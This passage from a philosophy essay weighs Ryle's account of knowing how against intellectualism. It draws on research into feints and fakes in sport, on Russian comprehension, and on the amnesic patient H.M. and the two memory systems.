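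Ryle could object that recognition is not enough for understanding, since even his spectator who cannot play chess can see that two people are playing it. To follow a guitarist in Ryle's sense, a viewer would have to notice that her fingering was clumsy. Vannuscorps and Caramazza partly meet this objection by citing earlier work in which people with such disorders were as good as anyone else at using fine details of a movement to judge an actor's state of mind or the action's likely outcome. No one in these experiments had to appraise a performance as a coach does, so the best evidence against Ryle on that point is still the existence of good coaches.

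### Chess, fencing and Russian

Chess, the game Ryle used as his example, is also the one that suits him best. The rules allow a player only a few dozen moves in a typical position. A spectator who can tell good moves from bad ones could consider each of them, choose the one she thinks best, and ask somebody else to move the piece. She would then be playing chess, though slowly. The same is true of bridge, where a player has at most thirteen cards to choose from. In such games, following and playing do use the same competence, as Löwenstein said of philosophy, and the opponents who misread the low heart are making a bridge player's mistake.

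In fencing, a person can know exactly which thrust to make and still be unable to make it. Experience of making thrusts may help her recognize them early, when there is little to see, but the evidence does not show that she needs it to recognize them at all. Ryle's claim has to be weaker for fencing. A spectator who mistakes a feint for a real attack must know something about attacks, but he may have learned it by watching.

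Language falls between the two. Listeners and speakers must both know the words and how they go together, but a speaker also has to find the words herself, and there are far too many possible sentences to try one by one. The grandchildren of Russian emigrants often understand everything their grandmother says in Russian but answer her in English, because they cannot recall the Russian words that they recognise at once when she says them. Our learner, too, might recognise *zamok* whenever he heard it but never manage to recall it when he wanted to mention a castle. He would still misunderstand the remark about the lock, even if he had never spoken a word of Russian, because his error comes from what he knows about understanding the language.

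## What a feint demands of the player and of the opponent

Someone who has never spoken Russian can misunderstand it, and someone who has never held a sword can fall for a feint. Making a feint is harder, because the fencer has to produce a movement that her opponent will misread, at a moment when the misreading will let her land a hit. It is less obvious what the opponent needs in order to be fooled. If a feint exploits the way a competent onlooker reads a performance, an incompetent onlooker might not fall for it.

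### Two actions with one opening

A feint has four steps:

1. Two actions begin alike, as the tying of Ryle's two knots does for the first ten motions.
2. The opponent takes the opening for the start of the likelier action.
3. He commits himself to a reply before the two actions diverge.
4. The feinter completes the less likely action, and his reply leaves him in the wrong place.

A feint requires an opponent for whom waiting is too risky. The onlooker who names the wrong knot at the tenth motion gets only as far as the second step. Nothing forces him to speak, and he could have named the right knot at the eleventh motion.

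A goalkeeper facing a penalty learns more the longer he watches the kicker, but has less time left to cross the goal. The kicker plants the standing leg about a quarter of a second before striking the ball, and according to *Action Intentions, Predictive Processing, and Mind Reading*, the leg's direction predicts the kick with about 80 per cent reliability. A tenth of a second before contact, the kicker's whole posture predicts it with about 85 per cent reliability.

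### How often to feint

Suppose a fencer has two attacks that start the same way, a real thrust at the shoulder and a feint that ends at the hip. Her opponent can parry high at once, which stops every real thrust and none of the feints, or parry low at once, which does the opposite. He can also wait until he sees where the blade is going. He then always chooses the right parry, but makes it in time in only six cases out of ten. If stopping an attack is worth 1 and failing to stop it is worth 0, an early parry is worth 1 when he guesses right and 0 when he guesses wrong, while waiting is worth 0.6 on average.

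His best choice depends on how often she feints.

| Share of feints | Parry high at once | Wait | Parry low at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | parry high |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | parry high or wait |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | wait |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | parry low |

If she feints in less than 40 per cent of her attacks, he should parry high, and every feint will succeed. If she feints in 40 to 60 per cent, he should wait. Her feints then no longer deceive him, but she still gains from them, because he stops only 60 attacks in a hundred and would stop them all if she never feinted. Above 60 per cent, the high opening is a sign of an attack on the hip, and a plain thrust at the shoulder would surprise him.

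The limit on how often she can feint depends on how fast her opponent is. Against a man who could wait and still stop eight attacks in ten, she could feint only 20 per cent of the time. Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), in *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*, describe a result that fits this reasoning, from an experiment with real penalty kicks. Fast-moving goalkeepers saved more of the deceptive kicks than slow-moving ones, probably because the slow ones had to start moving early, while the kicker's body was still misleading them.

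People also adjust to how often an opponent feints, without working out any odds. In basketball, a player makes a head fake by looking one way and passing the other. *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball* reports that these fakes disrupt people's reactions more when they are rare in a series than when they are frequent.

A fencer could know all of this as a set of facts. A coach who had only watched the bout could tell her how quick her opponent is, what he expects and how often she has feinted already.

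### Making the openings alike

The calculation assumes that the opponent cannot tell the two openings apart. Suppose the fencer drops her shoulder before half of her feints and never before a real thrust, and that he has noticed. If she feints 40 times in a hundred attacks, he stops the 60 real thrusts and also the 20 feints that her shoulder gives away. Feinting more often would help, but even at the best rate, about 57 in a hundred, he would stop about 71 attacks. She could have held him to 60 without the telltale shoulder, and she can't make up the difference however well she judges when to feint.

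Her coach can tell her about the shoulder, and then she knows one more fact. She still has to keep the shoulder up.

Timing raises the same difficulty. Polzien, Güldenpenning and Weigelt (2021), in *A question of (perfect) timing*, varied the interval between the head turn and the pass from 0 to 800 milliseconds, and found that a head fake disrupted people most when the head turned 300 milliseconds before the pass. A player can learn that figure in a moment but will need much longer to learn to turn his head that far ahead of the pass with a defender in front of him. Faking also hampers the player who does it, though less so with practice, according to *Practice reduces the costs of producing head fakes in basketball*. Researchers were still studying the effect of practice in 2025, in *How does practice modulate fake-production costs in a basketball task*.

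Pavese could reply that the right interval is part of a practical representation, which a person has only if she can carry out its instructions. The intellectualist can then count the player's timing as knowledge of a fact, but must concede that the figure in the book is not enough.

In card games, this part of the skill almost disappears. A bridge player who is third to play to a trick, and who holds both the queen and the jack, would normally play the jack. If she plays the queen, the others will conclude that somebody else has the jack. The queen looks the same whatever her reason for playing it, so she only has to play it without hesitating. She also needs to know the custom and to see that this is a good moment to break it. Ryle took one of his examples from cards, where an intellectualist can describe nearly the whole deception as the use of facts. A fencer who knows the relevant facts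 still has much more to do than a card player does.

### Failing on purpose

Ryle's clown, who tumbles on purpose in front of children, also has to make one action look like another. A film of his fall might look just like a film of a clumsy man's. For Ryle, the difference is the clown's skill, not a second, hidden performance in his head. A skill is not an event, so it is not the sort of thing a camera could record or fail to record.

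The clown, unlike the fencer, wants his audience to see through him. The children laugh because they know he meant to fall, and if they thought he had hurt himself they might cry. The fencer must hide what she is doing from her opponent until it is too late.

Plato discussed deliberate failure in his dialogue *Hippias Minor*. Socrates asks Hippias, a travelling teacher who is proud of his arithmetic, who would be best at giving false answers to a question such as "What is three times seven hundred?" An ignorant man who wanted to lie might say the right number by accident, since he doesn't know which number to avoid. Only the expert can be sure of getting it wrong every time. Socrates finds the same pattern in other activities, such as running, where a good runner can run slowly on purpose but a bad runner can't help being slow. He eventually concludes that a person who does wrong on purpose,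 if there is such a person, must be the good man. Hippias refuses to agree, and Socrates admits that he can't agree with himself either.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explained why the same expertise can produce opposite results. Something hot can only heat, but a doctor who understands health also understands its absence, so she can use the same knowledge to cure or to harm, depending on what she wants. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he avoided Socrates' conclusion by denying that practical wisdom is like a craft, since someone who errs on purpose may be a better craftsman for it but is not wiser.

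Aristotle also objected to Socrates' example of the man who limps on purpose. He argued that such a man is only imitating a limp, and that if he made himself lame on purpose he would be worse off than someone lame by accident. The fencer and the clown are also only imitating. The fencer succeeds in imitating a thrust, and she does not miss the shoulder, because she was never trying to hit it. A feint is therefore not a mistake, so Ryle's claim that mistakes are exercises of competences does not explain it.

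The examples of the arithmetician and the doctor fit intellectualism because the same information lets someone get things right or get them wrong on purpose. Whoever knows that the answer is 2,100 knows which number to avoid, and whoever knows the largest safe dose knows what would be too much. Deliberate mistakes are harder with bodily skills. Nearly everyone can walk, but few people could trip over a bucket convincingly, and Ryle's clown needed a lot of rehearsal. Similarly, a fencer with an excellent thrust may be unable to break it off halfway. To feint well, she needs practice at feinting as well as the ordinary skill.

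### Bluffs, lies and accidents

Raffan and colleagues treat "fake", "feint", "trick" and "bluff" as synonyms. This does no harm for their purposes, but a bluff works differently from a feint. A poker player who raises with a weak hand really is raising, and everyone at the table knows it. She misleads them only about her cards. She hopes they will fold, since a player who calls the bet will find her out. A fencer who feints wants her opponent to respond, and has another attack ready for when he does.

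A liar says something she believes to be false and relies on her hearer to know what the words mean and to take her word for it, but the fencer has not given her word about anything. Raffan and colleagues borrow many of their terms from a theory of deception in conversation, but they note that it assumes people expect each other to be honest. Athletes expect their opponents to deceive them. A footballer who exaggerates a small trip to win a penalty is more like the liar, because he wants the referee to believe something false about what has already happened. The referee must rely partly on what players show him.

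Raffan and colleagues also separate *deceit*, in which a player gives false signs of what he will do, from *disguise*, in which he hides the true ones. A perfect disguise keeps the opponent from knowing what is coming, while a good feint makes him think he knows. Disguise can require no skill from the player. In one experiment they describe, skilled viewers lost some of their advantage in predicting penalties when the kickers wore shirts with circles or zigzags, although the kickers had not tried to deceive anybody.

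Raffan and colleagues define a deceptive movement by the player's intention. A penalty-taker who loses his balance as the goalkeeper dives the wrong way has made what they call an honest mistake, while a beginner who tries to feint has acted deceptively even if he fools nobody. The tennis player Pete Sampras is a harder case. His childhood coach reportedly called out where to serve only when the serve was well under way, and Sampras learned to serve in every direction with nearly the same motion. As an adult he probably didn't think about hiding anything, so by their definition his serve was difficult to read but not a disguise. Ryle might have been less strict, because he held that training can leave a person with an intelligent way of acting that needs no separate thought, and Sampras presumably knew why his serve was worth having.

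### Who ought to fall for a feint

The bridge player who breaks custom with her queen can deceive only people who know the custom. A guest who knows only that he must follow suit draws no conclusion about the jack, so he has nothing to be wrong about, like the passer-by who makes no sense of a Russian remark. A feint that depends on the opponent's knowledge of the game should therefore not deceive a complete novice.

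Many feints depend on expectations that people have whether or not they know the game. When a man walking towards us in a corridor leans to his left, we expect him to go left, and we have read bodies this way since early childhood. A rugby player who leans one way and runs the other exploits the same expectation, so a novice should fall for the feint, perhaps more often than an experienced player who has seen it many times.

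Both predictions are compatible with Ryle's remark if the competent onlooker needs competence only in what the feint exploits. If novices fell equally for every sort of feint, it would be hard to see what their mistakes had to do with mastery.

### What happens when people watch fakes

In a typical experiment, viewers watch a film that stops before the outcome and predict whether the player will go left or right. Viewers who cannot read the movement will be right about half the time, while those fooled by the fake will do worse. Researchers can therefore use the score to distinguish misreading a movement from being unable to read it.

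#### Sidesteps and passes

Jackson, Warren and Abernethy (2006), in *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement*, showed 14 skilled rugby players and 14 novices films of a player changing direction, with or without a deceptive movement. The fakes misled the novices but not the skilled players. Raffan and colleagues add that the novices did as well as the skilled players on the runs without a fake, so they could evidently read a runner's movements. Both groups were more confident about the films that contained a fake, which suggests that the novices were not merely guessing.

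Later work showed that skilled players fall for sidesteps too. Warren-West and Jackson (2020), in *Seeing the Bigger Picture*, noticed that most experiments had started when viewers were already recovering from the fake. They cut their films at eight points, some earlier than that, and tested 15 players from university and national leagues and 15 recreational players. Both groups became less accurate as the fake took effect and then recovered, but the better players lost less accuracy and recovered sooner. Over the six cuts that Warren-West and Jackson analysed, the better players were right 83 per cent of the time and the recreational players 78 per cent.

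A runner can twist his shoulders one way and run the other, but his weight has to move in the direction he runs. Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, put rugby players and novices in front of a virtual attacker and found that the experts were guided by the movement of his centre of mass, while the novices were guided by the misleading turn of his trunk and placing of his outside foot. When the viewers could move to intercept him, the experts waited longer before moving and made fewer errors. In terms of the fencing example, they had made waiting more valuable. Warren-West and Jackson object that the films in this research covered only the recovery, so the movement of the centre of mass may explain how people escape from a fake but not why they fall for it.

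In *Detecting deception in a bluffing body* (2009), Sebanz and Shiffrar asked experienced basketball players and novices to tell fake passes from real ones. The two groups did about equally well when judging from the player's posture alone, but when they had to rely on movement alone, only the experts could tell the difference. The novices may have been unable to read either kind of pass from movement, so their failure does not show that the fakes misled them.

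*Trust My Face* (Kunde, Skirde and Weigelt, 2011) tested sixteen psychology students who had no experience of basketball. They saw photographs of a player passing to the left or right, and pressed a key to show which. In half of the 400 test pictures, the player made a head fake by looking the other way. The students took an average of 348 milliseconds to respond to these pictures, against 326 for the rest, and made errors on 4.7 per cent of them, against 1.1 per cent. They needed no knowledge of basketball to be affected by the head fake, because people everywhere tend to look where they are about to act.

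But the students still answered correctly more than 95% of the time. In further experiments, Kunde and colleagues traced the delay to perception. The turned head made the direction of the pass harder to see, but did not make the students start to move towards where the player was looking. So the head fake in these photographs mostly hindered the students rather than misleading them. In a match, a player turns his head before he passes, and a defender who has already moved by the time of the pass has fully misread him.

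Ordinary people can also detect false movements. In a 1983 experiment that Raffan and colleagues describe, actors lifted boxes of various weights, then lifted a light one while pretending it was heavy. Viewers saw only points of light on the actors' joints and had no special experience of the task, yet they were very good at spotting the pretence. People's everyday understanding of how bodies move makes them vulnerable to a sidestep, but it also helps them notice when a movement is false.

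#### When experience makes things worse

*How to Trick Your Opponent* reviewed 24 articles on deceptive movements in sport, with 1,166 participants. Fakes made prediction harder in 17 of the 21 studies that compared them with honest movements, and experts did better than novices in 16 studies. The review found one exception, in French boxing. Boxers watched films of an attacker and moved a joystick to respond to a blow or an opening, but were supposed to leave it still for a feint. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition of the opponent's intentions in sailing*, a study of sailors, reports that experts responded to 47 per cent of the feints, intermediate boxers to 30 per cent and beginners to 23 per cent.

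This would fit the idea that beginners can't see a blow coming early enough to be wrong about it. However, beginners may have responded less often to everything, and the figures for feints can't show whether they did. Warren-West and Jackson suggest instead that the experts were more willing to respond because ignoring a real punch has such serious consequences.

Penalty kicks provide better evidence. In *Fooling the Kickers but not the Goalkeepers*, Tomeo and colleagues (2012) asked expert kickers, goalkeepers and novices to predict the ball's direction from films of penalty kicks. In some films the ball went where the kicker's early movements suggested, and in others it did not. Kickers and goalkeepers were better than novices at predicting the real direction from these movements. But when the movements and the ball did not match, kickers were wrong more often than both goalkeepers and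 novices.

So the novices were worse at reading the kick and less likely to be misled by it. They were still misled sometimes, as one would expect, since anyone who has seen a ball kicked has some idea of where it will go.

This result may differ from the rugby results because of how the fakes were made. A real sidestep is an imitation, and an experienced viewer may see a flaw in it. Tomeo and colleagues decided whether the ball's direction would match the kicker's movements, so his early movements may have contained no flaw to find. If so, until the later part of the kick, experience could only mislead the kickers who were watching. A perfect imitation should fool an expert more than anyone else, because he relies on details that others don't notice.

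The goalkeepers are a problem for this explanation, because they could read the kick too. They may have been slower to trust the early signs. Raffan and colleagues report that handball goalkeepers and outfield players were equally good at telling real throws from fakes, but the goalkeepers were more inclined to call a throw a fake. Goalkeepers face many fakes and have the most to lose by moving too soon.

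The success of a basketball shot fake depends heavily on how long it looks like a real shot. *From Gaze to Game*, a 2025 review of eye-tracking research, describes a study in which 15 expert defenders recognised more fakes than 16 novices did. *Shot deception in basketball* reports that fakes deceived people more when the imitation of a shot lasted longer, and that these longer fakes affected experts too. In professional games in the United States, about 73 per cent of shot fakes succeed.

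None of these experiments tests the prediction about complete novices as strictly as the bridge example would. People asked to press a button for left or right already know the possibilities, because the researchers have told them. Ryle's point about the card-player was that someone ignorant of the game could not have thought of the manoeuvre at all. To test that, researchers would have to ask people who have never seen fencing what they think is going on. Most would probably say that one person is trying to stab the other, and even that much understanding would be enough for them to fall for a false thrust.

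### Whether it helps to know about fakes

Misreading a feint does not seem to be due to ignorance of some fact, since people who are told the fact are still misled. Warren-West and Jackson told their players beforehand that half of the runs would be deceptive, so a runner's first change of direction was no guide to where he would end up. Yet as the fake developed, both groups became more inclined to treat it as real. Kunde and colleagues told their students to ignore the player's head, but the students could not. They did no better with practice or on trials straight after a fake, though Ahmad Alaboud (2012), in *Deception in sports*, later found some sign that a second head fake in a row has less effect.

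More specific advice has not worked much better. In a basketball study that Raffan and colleagues discuss, expert coaches told defenders to concentrate on the attacker's torso. Both skilled and less skilled defenders kept looking at the head or the ball, and the fakes still deceived them.

True information can even make matters worse. In *Knowledge is Power*, Jackson, Barton and Bishop projected life-sized films of an oncoming footballer to 15 semi-professional and 15 recreational players, who stepped left or right as if to intercept him. In half the films he performed a stepover, moving his foot across the ball as if to take it one way and then taking it the other. Before each set of 12 films, an on-screen message gave the odds of his going each way, which were equal, about two to one, or about five to one.

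The information was correct, and it helped viewers when he went the likely way without a trick. But it also made them easier to fool when he pretended to go the likely way and then didn't. In the five-to-one sets, viewers were slightly worse overall at telling left from right than when the chances were equal. The less skilled players relied on the information more, since they could see less for themselves.

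If a feinter knows that her opponent has studied her habits, she should pretend to do what she usually does. In the fencing example, he parries high because he knows that most of her attacks go to the shoulder.

Ryle's defenders can say that these players had the relevant facts and still could not apply them, like the classmate who knows the rule about Russian stress but keeps hearing "castle". An intellectualist can reasonably answer that two equal lines can look unequal to a person who has just measured them, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know their length or lacks a skill. Likewise, if a turned head makes a pass harder to see, as Kunde and colleagues found, knowing about head fakes would not make it easier to see. But this answer does not explain well why the skilled players saw more in the same films. They had acquired something that reduced the effect of the fakes and that the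 others did not get from the warnings.

Practice sometimes helps players judge feints. *The Perception of Deceptive Information Can Be Enhanced by Training* reports that badminton players judged deceptive shots better after training with blurred films, which removed fine visual detail but kept the larger movements of the body. Raffan and colleagues found a similar improvement in handball goalkeepers who watched edited films of throws for 20 minutes a day for a week. Some films stopped just before the thrower released the ball, some ran slowly and showed only his upper body, and some had an arrow pointing to where the ball would go. These goalkeepers became better at predicting throws, while others who watched ordinary match footage did not. The trained goalkeepers still did worse against fakes than against genuine throws.

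## What amnesia and motor skill show about how mastery is stored

A week of suitable practice can help a goalkeeper deal with fakes, but warnings about them do little. Many psychologists would say this is because the brain stores facts and skills separately. *Declarative memory* holds facts and events, such as that Sussex is a county or that it rained at breakfast, and people can usually report what it contains. *Procedural memory* holds skills. According to *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009), people build these up gradually, with "little ability to report what is being learned". Some philosophers infer that Ryle was right to treat knowing how as a separate kind of knowledge.

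### A man who learned without remembering

Much of the evidence comes from one man, known as H.M., who had suffered from epilepsy since childhood. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became far less frequent, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. He once kept the number 584 in mind for fifteen minutes by rehearsing it and combining its digits in various ways. When the conversation turned to something else, he forgot the whole episode.

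In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that the amnesic patient H.M. could still learn a skill. She gave him a five-pointed star with a double outline and asked him to draw a line between the outlines while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. People who try this tend to move the pencil the wrong way when they reach a point of the star. H.M. made thirty attempts over three days, and Milner counted how often his line strayed outside the outlines. His errors followed a typical learning curve (Milner, Squire and Kandel, *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Study of Memory*, 1998), and he kept his improvement from one day to the next. At the end he had no idea that he had ever done the task before.

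In a talk to the AAAS (2013), an American scientific association, Milner recalled that H.M. had learned at a normal rate, but her original study gave no results for healthy people. Researchers who later compared him with other people found that he started motor tasks at a lower level but still improved. Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, a textbook chart, shows one such experiment, with seven attempts in each session. H.M. did the task on three successive days and again after a week, fifteen days and nearly a year. He kept improving, though he never remembered the earlier sessions.

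Milner and colleagues credit Ryle with anticipating the discovery. But they take his "knowing how" to mean motor skill, although he wrote at least as much about chess, argument and foreign languages. H.M. would have forgotten the rules of a new card game soon after playing it. The memory he kept also includes much that Ryle would not have called knowing how, such as learning to blink at a tone that usually comes before a puff of air. The division between the two memory systems therefore differs from Ryle's division between two kinds of knowledge, even if it supports part of what he said.

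### The argument from two memory systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument against intellectualism in roughly these steps:

1. The procedural system is distinct from the declarative system.
2. The procedural system alone stores knowledge of how to perform bodily skills.
3. The declarative system alone stores propositional knowledge.
4. So some knowing how does not require propositional knowledge.

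H.M.'s case is evidence for the first step. He could not store new facts about the star, so his improvement between Monday and Wednesday must have come from something else.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reject the second step. They point out that H.M. had the task explained to him every time and used the explanation while he drew. He soon forgot it, but it doesn't follow that he could have managed without it. They also cite an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could work out by looking. The patients' movements improved over several days, but only because the researchers explained the tools again each day. Someone who had to be told before every match what a racket is for would not be a skilled tennis player, and Stanley and Krakauer think these patients had not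 acquired a skill in the ordinary sense either.

The reply is especially strong for feints. If a fencer with H.M.'s injury practised a new feint for a week, her false thrust might become smoother, but each morning her coach would have to tell her that the thrust is meant to draw a parry. Until he did, she couldn't make it in order to deceive anyone, and so she couldn't feint with it.

But H.M. presumably heard much the same instructions on the third day as on the first, so they explain how he could do the task at all but not why he drew better on the third. Stanley and Krakauer attribute the improvement to "motor acuity", the steadier and smoother movement that comes with practice. They compare it to an improvement in eyesight and deny that it is knowledge. As they note, healthy people adapt to a distortion like the mirror even when doing so runs against their intentions, which is not how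 people normally use what they know.

#### What the facts leave out

Ellen Fridland and Neil Levy have therefore defended a weaker second step, that declarative knowledge is not the whole of knowing how. H.M.'s need for instructions is consistent with this claim, and Stanley and Krakauer themselves say that skill involves more than knowledge of facts. The two sides disagree about what else it involves.

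In *They've lost control*, Fridland argues that a theory of skill must explain control, the precise ways a performer adjusts and guides her actions. She objects that Stanley reduces control to a passive, automatic process. If Stanley is right, most of the difference between a convincing feint and a feeble one is not part of what the fencer knows.

Research on movement gives Fridland some support. In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed that the nervous system corrects the variations in a movement that affect its result and leaves the others alone. A practised fencer's elbow might then take a slightly different path each time, while the point of her sword always seems to be heading for the shoulder. Practice would have fitted her movements to the purpose of the feint, which the comparison with sharper eyesight does not capture. But a mechanism without knowledge might still do the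 fitting.

Levy (2017) argues in *Embodied savoir-faire* that intellectualism is "only half right", because knowing how typically requires motor representations as well as propositional knowledge. A motor representation is a state of the nervous system that specifies a movement and what should result from it. Levy holds that these states are more than dispositions to move because they have content, but that this content is not a proposition.

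Intellectualists can answer him in two ways. Pavese argues in *Practical representation* that motor representations are a kind of practical representation, since they break a task into operations the body can perform. On her account, they are part of how a skilled person grasps a fact. Robertson and Hutto (2023) reject this proposal in *Against intellectualism about skill*. One reason to doubt it is that motor representations need not involve concepts, as Pavese agrees, so it is unclear how they help the fencer *know* that this is a way to feint, rather than just do it.

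Yuri Cath suggests instead that a person may need motor representations in order to know how to do something, without their being part of the knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer similarly observe that a person needs good eyesight to tell somebody the colour of a desk, though what she knows is a fact. But once she has seen the desk, she can report its colour with her eyes shut, whereas the fencer cannot make the feint without her motor representations. In the fencer's case, they therefore look more like part of the skill than a means of acquiring it.

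van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, find an apparent contradiction in Stanley and Krakauer's position, because the claim that skill depends on knowledge seems to treat the two as separate things from the start. The tension is real but not fatal. A cake depends on flour, and one can say so while distinguishing flour from the other ingredients. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, thinks that they are right about top athletes, who draw on facts to go on improving after their movements have become fluent. This is evidence that facts contribute to high levels of skill, and Fridland and Levy need not deny it.

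### Catchers who are wrong about their own eyes

If only the declarative system stores propositional knowledge, and declarative knowledge is what people can put into words, then anyone who knows a fact must be able to state it. But skilled people often can't say how they do what they do.

Some skilled people are even wrong about how they do what they do. A person catching a ball looks one or more times during its flight to where it is about to be. Experienced players don't know they do this and believe they watch the ball the whole way. The philosophers Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson use this example to argue against intellectualism. The players know how to catch, and looking ahead is part of how they do it, but they don't believe that it is. A fencer could also be wrong about where she looks while she waits for her opponent to parry.

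Pavese replies that someone can have both a false belief and a true one about the same thing. A woman may believe that her neighbour is honest and that the man she saw behind a hedge last night is a spy, without realising that they are the same man. Similarly, a catcher may have a false belief about her eyes and still believe, correctly, that the way she is catching now works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that she must have the true belief. On one influential account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. The catcher intentionally catches ball after ball by a method that includes looking ahead, so she believes that the method is a way to catch.

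This makes such beliefs very easy to have. Irina, the skater whose body does a perfect salchow while she thinks she is doing something else, also succeeds by the same method every time. She too could say, "This is how I do it," and be right. Yet she supposedly doesn't know how to do a salchow. An intellectualist can reply that Irina is wrong about what a salchow is, whereas the catcher knows what catching is and is wrong only about her eyes. This distinction is sensible, but it implies that a person needs true beliefs about what she sets out to do, not about every movement by which she does it. What the catcher knows then doesn't include her eye movements.

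#### Knowing and being able to say

Stanley and Krakauer deny that people must be able to state what they know. They quote Fodor, who observed that dogs, cats and small children know how to do things that they can't explain, and that explaining is a further skill. They also quote Wittgenstein's comparison between knowing the height of Mont Blanc and knowing how a clarinet sounds. It would be odd if someone knew the height but couldn't say it, but nobody expects a person who knows the clarinet's sound to be able to describe it.

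They add a dilemma about what counts as stating a fact. If a statement may include words such as "this", then Stanley's punch-drunk boxer states what he knows when he demonstrates it. If it may not, then some ordinary knowledge of facts cannot be stated either, as when a person sees the edge of a mysterious object and knows only that *this* is partly hidden. Either way, the boxer's inability to describe his method does not show that he lacks knowledge of a fact.

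The boxer can point to a punch, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a person may carry out only part of a method on any one occasion. A fencer who says "like this" shows one feint against one opponent. She can't point to the rest of her way of feinting, which includes what she would do if he were taller or slower to parry.

The case of H.M. gives a different reason not to rely on what people say. In 1962 he took a test in which he had to sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out from the examiner's responses when the rule had changed. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, report that he completed all six stages without difficulty, but thought afterwards that he had followed a single rule throughout. He had followed each rule intelligently and dropped it when it stopped working, but then forgot that he had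 done so. A false report afterwards is therefore poor evidence about what guided someone at the time.

Rats and monkeys can't state anything, so scientists who study animals use another test. They look for memories that an animal can use flexibly and draw on to make inferences in a new situation. This seems a better mark of knowing a fact than being able to state it. It also makes the catcher's case clearer, because she can't use the information about her eye movements to advise a friend or to predict where another player will look. By this test, that information belongs with skill, whether or not she could point to it.

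### Words and grammar

The two memory systems suggest a compromise for language. Michael Ullman, one of the researchers who studied children's use of "goed", proposed that declarative memory holds words, including irregular forms such as "went", while procedural memory holds the grammar that combines words and adds regular endings. Procedural memory relies partly on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that also help control movement.

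In 1997 Ullman and colleagues tested the idea by asking patients to complete sentences such as "Every day I dig a hole. Yesterday I ___ a hole." Patients with Alzheimer's disease, who had trouble remembering words and facts, did worse with irregular verbs than with regular ones. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the basal ganglia and suppresses movement, tended to do worse with regular and invented verbs than with irregular ones. Some patients with Huntington's disease, which affects the basal ganglia differently and causes unwanted movements, also added unwanted endings to verbs, saying "dugged".

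Later results have been mixed. In 2005, C. E. Longworth and colleagues tested patients with several kinds of damage to the basal ganglia and found no special difficulty with regular past tenses. Phillip Hamrick, Jarrad Lum and Ullman combined earlier studies in 2018 and found that people's vocabulary was related to their performance on declarative learning tasks, and children's grammar to their performance on procedural ones. But in 2023 a larger review by Cátia Oliveira, Lisa Henderson and Emma Hayiou-Thomas found little evidence that language ability is related to procedural learning. Common tests of procedural learning also give the same person quite different scores on different days, which makes any real connection hard to detect.

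Amnesia partly fits the proposal. H.M. learned few of the words that entered English after his operation, and in one experiment he had trouble defining them. Yet Milner and colleagues note that amnesic patients can learn the regularities of an artificial grammar from strings of letters. H.M. also kept the words he already knew. He could rephrase complicated sentences and understand jokes that depend on a word with two meanings, which our learner cannot do with *zamok*. The regions he lost therefore seem to matter more for learning words than for keeping them. Some researchers dispute how normal H.M.'s language was, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* describes deficits in it. He also had damage outside the hippocampus, so such deficits would be hard to trace to one system.

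#### Two ways to misread a Russian sentence

If Ullman is right, misunderstandings of vocabulary and of grammar could have different sources. The learner who takes "lock" for "castle" lacks an entry in declarative memory. The same learner might also hear *mamu lyubit doch'*, "the daughter loves Mum". The Russian words come in the order "Mum loves daughter", and only the ending *-u* shows that Mum is the one who is loved. The learner knows all three words but follows the order as he would in English, and so takes the sentence to mean that Mum loves the daughter. In a Russian child, that error would suggest that the child had not yet mastered the ending through the procedural system.

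In the learner it probably would not. Ullman thinks that adults learning a language rely on declarative memory for its grammar at first, and come to rely on procedural memory with practice. A beginner who has never heard of the ending lacks a fact, just as he does with *zamok*. His classmate may know the ending, as she knows the rule about stress, but lack the procedure for applying it in time. So the source of a misunderstanding would depend on how far the person had progressed and on whether it involved a word or an ending.

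A single error can also involve both systems, as when a child fails to recall "went" and says "goed" instead.

On this picture, Ryle's partial master of Russian has two sorts of mastery, one of words and one of grammar. An intellectualist who accepted that all factual knowledge is declarative could count only the mastery of words as factual knowledge. A defender of tacit grammar would resist this division by saying that the procedural system stores rules too. The patients' errors don't rule that out, because they indicate which parts of a language fail together but not whether the part that fails is a set of represented rules or a trained habit of combining words.

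### Whether a different store means a different kind of knowledge

Even if the brain stores words and grammar separately, they may still be the same kind of knowledge. The brain can also change where it stores its memory of a fact. When researchers showed H.M. the faces of people who had become famous in different decades, he did at least as well as other people with those from before his operation, but badly with those from after it. Squire explains that a new memory depends on the hippocampus and the regions around it, and that over time other parts of the cortex become able to support it alone. A schoolboy's knowledge that Sussex is a county presumably changes in the same way, but nobody would say that it becomes a different kind of knowledge.

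Milner and colleagues give a better reason for the distinction when they say that declarative memory "can be either true or false" and the other kind is neither. That would be a difference in kind wherever the brain stored the two. But it is part of how they characterise the systems, and H.M.'s improvement at tracing the star does not establish it. His hand went the wrong way at first because his nervous system in effect expected the pencil to go where it would go without a mirror. That expectation was inaccurate, and practice corrected it. If Levy is right that motor representations have content, they can at least fit the world or fail to fit it, as a map can. It remains open whether fitting the world in that way is enough for knowing a fact.

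#### What would count against each view

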